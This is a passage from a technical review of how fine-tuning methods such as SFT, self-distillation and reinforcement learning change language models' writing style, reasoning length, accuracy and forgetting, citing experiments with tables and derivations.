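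Accuracy did not fall in this experiment, probably because the student's training attempts had no reasoning traces. Kaur and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy stayed at about 59% after self-distillation on attempts without traces but fell to 53.2% when the attempts included them. The harm seems to arise when the teacher scores a long reasoning trace.

Even so, a solution to the problem being solved may not be the only source of harm. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared full solutions, final answers, and worked solutions to unrelated problems, and OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse in every condition tested.

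### Why shorter reasoning helps on narrow tasks

SDPO's developers had reported higher accuracy and much shorter answers in chemistry and programming. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to task coverage, meaning how varied the training problems are and how much the test problems differ from them. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and the test questions are of the same types. The programming set has 131 problems, and the developers trained and tested on all of them, holding back only some of the test cases.

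If every problem needs the same approach, a student model can learn it and gains little from considering others. When it stops considering them, its answers get shorter without getting worse. If the problems vary, the student has to find out which approach works for each one.

To test this, Kim and colleagues used SDPO and GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics questions, with reasoning traces turned off. With up to 128 questions, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, further shortening began to hurt performance, and SDPO's training score fell behind GRPO's. GRPO wrote longer answers as the number of questions grew.

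SDPO hurt performance on unfamiliar problems from AIME 2024 and MATH-500 most when the training set was smallest, which was also when it removed the most hedging. Training on more questions reduced the loss, but even with the full collection, the model did worse than before training. GRPO did better the more questions it had. Self-distillation on a small training set therefore looks good only if the test problems resemble the training problems.

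Adhinarta and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry and tested it on other subjects as well. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Before | After SDPO on chemistry | After GRPO on chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | 68.9 |
| Biology | 30.5 | 27.1 | 31.1 |
| Materials science | 59.0 | 36.0 | 62.3 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 46.6 | 60.3 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 30.6 | 59.1 |

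SDPO did better than GRPO in chemistry, but the model trained with SDPO lost an average of 16.6 points on the other tests, while the one trained with GRPO gained 1.6. The science tests are multiple choice, so a model can often answer without a long derivation.

They also repeated the programming experiment with half of the problems kept out of training. For Qwen3-8B, SDPO raised the score on the training problems by 18.4 points, even on test cases it had not seen, but lowered the score on new problems by 2.5 points. GRPO raised the score on new problems by 3.7 points. The larger Qwen3-14B wrote fewer distinct programs per training problem after SDPO than after GRPO, which suggests that it had partly memorised solutions.

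### Chemistry without backtracking

A later chemistry experiment removed nearly all backtracking from a model's reasoning while its accuracy rose sharply. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a reaction's product from its starting materials. They gave the teacher, Kimi K3, the recorded product of each of 40,000 reactions, and it wrote a short explanation of how each product forms.

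Before training, Qwen3-8B used phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. The teacher's explanations contained them 0.23 times per 1,000 tokens, and after SFT on those explanations Qwen3-8B used them 0.27 times. Its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0%. Two further stages of training on its own attempts, first SFT on the correct ones and then preference tuning, raised accuracy to 42.8% and barely changed how often it used these phrases. Qwen3.8-27B, trained on the same explanations, went from 26.3% to 79.0%, well above the 57.4% that the teacher scored when it could not see the product.

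Putting the answer in the teacher's prompt supplied information the students needed, because the dataset often omits the reagent, the chemical that drives a reaction. Without seeing the product, a model may conclude that nothing happens. Kimi K3 predicted only 2.6% of reductions correctly by itself, but it could explain them once it saw the product. The students learned which product to expect when no reagent is listed. That knowledge applies to many reactions, whereas the solution to one competition problem may help little with the next.

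Part of the larger model's gain came from writing shorter responses. Before training, it finished reasoning within the 16,384-token limit in only 40.8% of cases, and 54.2% of those answers were right. After training, it answered within a few hundred tokens.

The experiment can't show whether backtracking would have helped, because no student trained on explanations that included it. Aneesh and colleagues had also asked the teacher to be concise and use fixed headings, so seeing the product may not be the reason its explanations lacked backtracking. When they asked the 8B student to consider alternatives, it backtracked more than twice as often but was no more accurate.

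When told that its answer was wrong, the 8B student also abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. After a neutral request to review its work, it abandoned 3% to 6% of its right answers. Aneesh and colleagues suspect that it never learned when and how to revise, since its training text rarely showed a revision. They did not run this test on the untrained model, which had almost no right answers to abandon, so the weakness may have existed before the training.

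### Shortening traces without showing the solution

Shorter traces cost less and arrive sooner, so developers have good reason to want them. Kim and colleagues list several methods that aim to shorten traces without losing accuracy. GFPO samples more attempts at each problem and trains the model only on those that are short or use their tokens efficiently. It removed 46% to 85% of the extra length that GRPO adds in science and programming. ConPress puts several questions in one prompt, which makes the model write less about each, and then trains the model on these shorter traces. This cut trace length by 30% to 60%.

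In both methods, the model finds the shorter route without seeing the solution, so the student learns something it can already do. Attempts that need more searching than the length limit allows tend to fail, and a developer can discard them. But an answer written with the solution in view passes the same correctness check even if the student could never have found the steps unaided.

OPSDC is especially comparable to Kim and colleagues' experiments because it is also a form of self-distillation. Its teacher gets an instruction to be concise in place of a solution. OPSDC shortened answers on MATH-500 by 57% to 59%. Training on solution-guided answers had lowered the 7B model's score on the same test by 27 points.

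## Why style changes first, and what decides whether capability follows

Training changed how the students wrote in all eight sets of experiments, but its effect on their capability ranged from large gains to large losses.

| Training text | Who wrote it | What it covered | Style | Capability | Was any loss reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers for the 2023 copies | ChatGPT | Everyday requests | Soon close to ChatGPT's | Flat or lower on four benchmarks; targeted examples raised factual accuracy | Not tested |
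| Tuning data of chat models compared word by word | Various, including ChatGPT | General instructions, safety | New openers, lists and disclaimers | Facts mostly unchanged; arithmetic improved | No clear loss |
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | People | Many kinds of request | Uniform assistant style | Not measured; later studies found gains with more task data | No loss measured |
| Preference pairs | Other models | General requests | Large shifts in length and headings | Better mathematics in one study, slightly worse programming | Not tested |
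| Examples of good conduct | Mostly Claude models | Everyday answers, dilemmas, temptations | Teacher's phrasing, sometimes its name | Conduct improved if the text showed or explained it | Later training undid part of the improvement |
| Worked solutions | Reasoning models, some people | Mostly mathematics and programming | Long traces with frequent "wait" | Large gains in mathematics | Side losses not tested |
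| Another model's chat answers | Llama, Claude, GPT and others | Everyday requests | Teacher's phrasing replaced the student's | Mathematics fell sharply in some pairs | Mostly yes |
| Solutions written with the answer in view | The student itself | Mostly mathematics | Shorter, with less hedging | Worse on varied problems, better on narrow tasks | Not tested directly |

Correct mathematical text led to the largest gains in one case and heavy losses in another, so the text's subject and correctness don't decide the outcome. A gain can also come with losses elsewhere. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on LIMO's solutions, which had helped a 32B model on both mathematics and science. The three models' scores fell in nearly every subject of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Llama-3-8B's score fell by 12.0% in engineering and 0.9% in mathematics.

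### The training signal on one token

The network gives every token $k$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the teacher wrote token $y$, the loss at that position is

$$\ell=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

To see how the loss responds to one score, differentiate with respect to $z_k$. The first term gives −1 if $k$ is the teacher's token and 0 otherwise, and the second gives $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$. The result is the predicted probability minus the target:

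$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbf 1[k=y]$$

A training step therefore raises the score of the teacher's token in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability.

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and the student assigns a probability of 0.05 to each of six style tokens and 0.9 to each of the other 94. Each style token adds −log 0.05, or 3.00, to the loss, for a total of 17.97. Each of the others adds 0.105, for a total of 9.90. The six style tokens therefore account for about 64% of the loss.

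The six style tokens' share of the training signal is smaller. The slope on the teacher's token has a size of 0.95 at each style token and 0.1 at each of the other 94 tokens, so the style tokens supply 5.7 of a total of 15.1, or 38%. That is still more than six times their 6% share of the text.

Style also recurs across training examples. If 1,000 answers all begin with "Certainly" and one of them mentions a particular theorem, a pass through the data pushes up the probability of "Certainly" 1,000 times and that of the theorem's name once. The pushes on "Certainly" come in similar contexts, so they change the parameters in similar directions and add up, while pushes on unrelated facts have much less in common.

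*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) calls the result gradient starvation, meaning that common phrases dominate the training updates before the model can learn the rare tokens that matter. This is plausible for short training runs but less so for longer ones, because under the formula a token with a probability of 0.99 has a slope of only −0.01 and barely changes the model. Gradient starvation explains why the 2023 copies had ChatGPT's tone so early, but not why their benchmark scores stayed flat as training went on.

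Some style tokens never become predictable. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) shows that when the target is a distribution $Q$ instead of a single token, the slope of the loss with respect to token $k$'s logit is $p_k-Q_k$, where $p_k$ is the student's probability for that token. Suppose a teacher writes "wait" in a fifth of otherwise similar places. Once the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.2, the updates that raise and lower that probability cancel on average, but the loss at those places still averages 0.50 nats.

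This may be why words that introduce a new line of reasoning remain hard to predict after SFT. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* found that routine calculations such as "3 + 2 = 5" had a low loss, while these words had an average loss of 1.53 with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and 1.78 with gpt-oss-120b, far above the average for all tokens. So a high loss on these words doesn't necessarily mean the student is still learning from them.

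### Where the signal lies in real answers

In the invented answer, all the improbable tokens are stylistic, but real training data is more mixed. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* measured the probabilities that six models gave to the tokens in MedCalc, a set of medical calculations with worked solutions. The median was close to 1, even though the models did poorly on the test questions. The few improbable tokens came from unfamiliar phrasing or missing knowledge, such as a conversion factor for drug doses.

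Those few tokens were essential. In one run, the experimenters multiplied each token's loss by its probability, so that improbable tokens counted least. Qwen3-4B then reached only 21.7% accuracy on MedCalc, compared with 57.8% after ordinary SFT at the same learning rate. Giving improbable tokens less weight suppresses new knowledge as well as style.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, measured the KL divergence between teacher and student at each token in OPSD, the form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees the solution. Across three Qwen3 models and four combinations of settings, the divergence averaged 0.33 to 0.92 at style words and 0.04 to 0.14 at mathematical words. Capping the contribution of any single token kept training from collapsing. The averages come from only ten problems, and the list of style words includes "because", "check" and "approach",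 which can be part of the reasoning.

The signal is also strongest near the beginning of an answer. In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base by on-policy distillation and varied which part of each answer they trained on. The base model solved 5.2% of AIME 2024. After 30 steps of training on only the first 1,024 tokens, it solved 34.8%, compared with 40.0% when trained on whole answers and 15.8% to 23.8% when trained on other stretches of about the same length.

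A thousand tokens is far more than a greeting, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the student is worse at planning a solution than at carrying it out. Training a 1.7B student on only the first 256 tokens of each output raised its MATH-500 score from 20.1% to 50.0% but lowered its GPQA score from 11.2% to 1.0%.

SFT also lowers the loss unevenly across tokens. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) taught 120 invented facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested it on new phrasings of the questions. After five passes through the data, the median loss was about 0.0001. Over the next seven passes, the mean loss rose by 60% because predictions got worse on a small group of tokens that the model already predicted badly. The share of wrong answers rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. The mean loss is a poor guide to what a student has learned because a few tokens can dominate it.

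### Why capability may not follow

One explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that pretraining has already fixed what a model can do. One reason to expect this, according to *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), is that pretraining text is so broad that a model probably already has some ability relevant to a new task. The paper adds that this may be only the ability to detect some incidental feature, which works on the training examples but fails elsewhere.

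If this explanation is right, a few examples should be enough, and a student should solve only problems that its base model could solve with better prompts or more attempts. Chat tuning and the large gain from ten worked solutions mostly fit. But two students learned things that were not in their pretraining text. Llama-3 8B learned about later news events, and another partly learned to predict the outputs of a random neural network. The pass@k result for DeepSeek's 7B student is weaker evidence against the explanation, since a better prompt might have helped its base model.

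The training text may instead contain too little information about the ability. In that case, more text about the task should help, but more text about other things should not. Accuracy on school word problems did keep rising up to 7,500 examples, while more general chat did not improve the 2023 copies. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that after SFT a student uses only the strategies its examples demonstrate, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because training on 817 long solutions made Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct much better at mathematics, while training on 100,000 short ones made it worse.

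That contrast suggests that finished answers contain the results of a computation but not the computation itself. If so, students should gain most from text that spells out the steps, and do worse after training on text that omits a search they will have to do themselves. The gains from R1's traces fit this, as do the losses from shuffled steps and from solutions written with the answer in view. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) likewise found that imitating a stronger model's text did not pass on computation absent from the text.

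The chemistry student models improved greatly after training on text with almost no search in it, but they had mainly lacked knowledge, which a finished explanation can supply. Small student models also did better with short solutions than with long traces, so spelling out the steps helps only if the student can follow them.

The student that got better at counting letters after training on its teacher's unrelated answers is harder to explain, even if elicitation accounts for part of its gain. Text can apparently pass on information that a reader would never find in it, but mainly to a student that started from the same model as the teacher.

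Different explanations can be true of different students, and a developer can test for each of the three. If a better prompt raises the base model's score to the student's level, the base model already had the ability. If more examples of the same kind help, the student lacked information. If the same solutions help only after someone writes out the missing steps, the student needed to see the computation.

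### Overwritten, unused or short of working text

A student that gets worse may have lost the ability itself. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a toy model how SFT can cause this. The model is a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one, with a share $\beta$ for the old:

$$q_\beta=\beta\,p_{\text{old}}+(1-\beta)\,p_{\text{new}}$$

If the training text shows only the new behaviour, SFT minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_\beta)$. The minimum is at $\beta=0$, because any probability left on the old behaviour goes to text that never appears in training. If a share $\lambda$ of the training text shows the old behaviour, the best $\beta$ is $\lambda$. Real training usually stops well before the optimum, but the toy model shows why developers mix in examples of behaviour they want to keep.

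Overwriting shows most clearly when a language model loses knowledge of real geography after training on invented places with similar names. Llama-3.3-70B may be another case, as it recovered only partly after full-parameter training on another model's answers.

Most of the off-model students kept the ability but stopped using it. Adding a label to the prompt or briefly retraining the student on its own chat answers restored its use.

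A student may also keep the ability to carry out each step but stop writing the working that later steps need. Training on solutions written with the answer already known probably causes this. Zhao and colleagues saw a milder version when they ran ordinary SFT on concise solutions. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell from 61.8% to 59.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 61.2% to 58.6% for Qwen3-4B. They attribute the drop to shorter reasoning. If they are right, making the student write as much as it did before should recover most of the lost accuracy, but they did not report such a test.

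Learning a style can itself cause wrong answers. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, studied a simple classifier that can express each of two answers in several ways and outputs whichever expression scores highest. Suppose the right answer to a question is yes, and the model gives "Yes" and "Correct" a probability of 30% each, "No" 38% and "Incorrect" 2%. The right answer has a total probability of 60%, but the most probable output is "No". A teacher that nearly always says no in one way, but uses the different ways of saying yes equally often, can push a student toward this error even if every example is correct.

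Liang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, SFT on such a teacher's outputs causes errors on a task the model had mastered, while reinforcement learning does not. The proof covers a linear model, and they tested it only in simulations, but it shows that a preference for certain wordings can be enough to cause forgetting.

### Smaller steps

SFT can severely reduce general ability. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, general scores fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Some such losses are avoidable. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (ICLR 2026) trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on MedCalc at two learning rates. Its general score averages tests of instruction following, school mathematics and, for two of the models, programming.

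| Learning rate | MedCalc accuracy | General score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| 0.000001 | 53.4% | 69.2% |

Taking steps a fifth of the size cost 2.4 points on the new task and preserved 31 points of general ability. The experimenters explain this with an upper bound on the general loss:

$$\text{general loss}\le k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

Here $\Delta$ is the improvement on the new subject, $\lambda$ is the effective size of each step, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. For the same improvement, smaller steps lower the bound, although the actual loss could be well below it with any step size.

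According to a related result, the largest safe step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of improbable tokens per example, so four times as many would halve it. An unfamiliar teacher's phrasing alone adds improbable tokens, so by this argument training on its text requires smaller steps. The off-model experiments fit this only loosely, since the perplexity of the teacher's text predicted little of the damage.

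The best learning rate also depends on the task. When a programming model learned mathematics from a much larger dataset, a rate of 0.000005 worked best, and a rate one-tenth as high limited what it learned. Training at a lower rate also takes more steps, and one model did best on MedCalc only after about 12 passes through the data. The experimenters did not test models with more than 8 billion parameters.

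### Distance from the starting model

*RL's Razor*, also presented at ICLR in 2026, relates forgetting to how far training moves the model. Shenfeld measures the distance on prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $\theta_0$ are the parameters before training. This is convenient for developers because they don't need to test every old ability to estimate the damage.

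The main test used a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. Further training taught it to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit. A curve based on the distance alone explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whether it had learned by SFT or reinforcement learning. In language models, the figure was 71%.

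Shenfeld then trained the network by SFT on the entirely correct labels that were closest to its existing predictions. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning itself. Whether SFT does harm therefore depends heavily on how close the teacher's text, even when correct, is to what the student already does. Reinforcement learning stays close because it can strengthen only what the model already writes.

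Later results mostly agree. In *GFT* (2026), SFT moved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further from its starting point than reinforcement learning did and caused more forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a Gemma student forgot more than a Qwen student after SFT on a Qwen teacher's text. But only the Gemma student had already been instruction-tuned, so it may not have forgotten more because its teacher came from a different model family.

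The blog essay *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* describes a small experiment that used SFT to train a model to fix bugs while changing as little code as possible. On unfamiliar bugs, that model still rewrote far too much, with an average edit score of 0.450 (lower is better). A student trained from it by on-policy distillation scored 0.059. The student was also slightly better at general programming, at 29.7% compared with the teacher's 28.6%, but that difference is too small to mean much. Training on its own text seems to have given the student the useful part of what a flawed teacher had learned.

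*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a result that contradicts the rule. A model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old skill than one trained by SFT, even though its outputs had moved further by KL divergence. SFT had reorganised more of the attention heads that performed the old task. Distance in output probabilities is a useful predictor of forgetting, but it can miss damage inside the network. Shenfeld also leaves open why this distance and forgetting are related.
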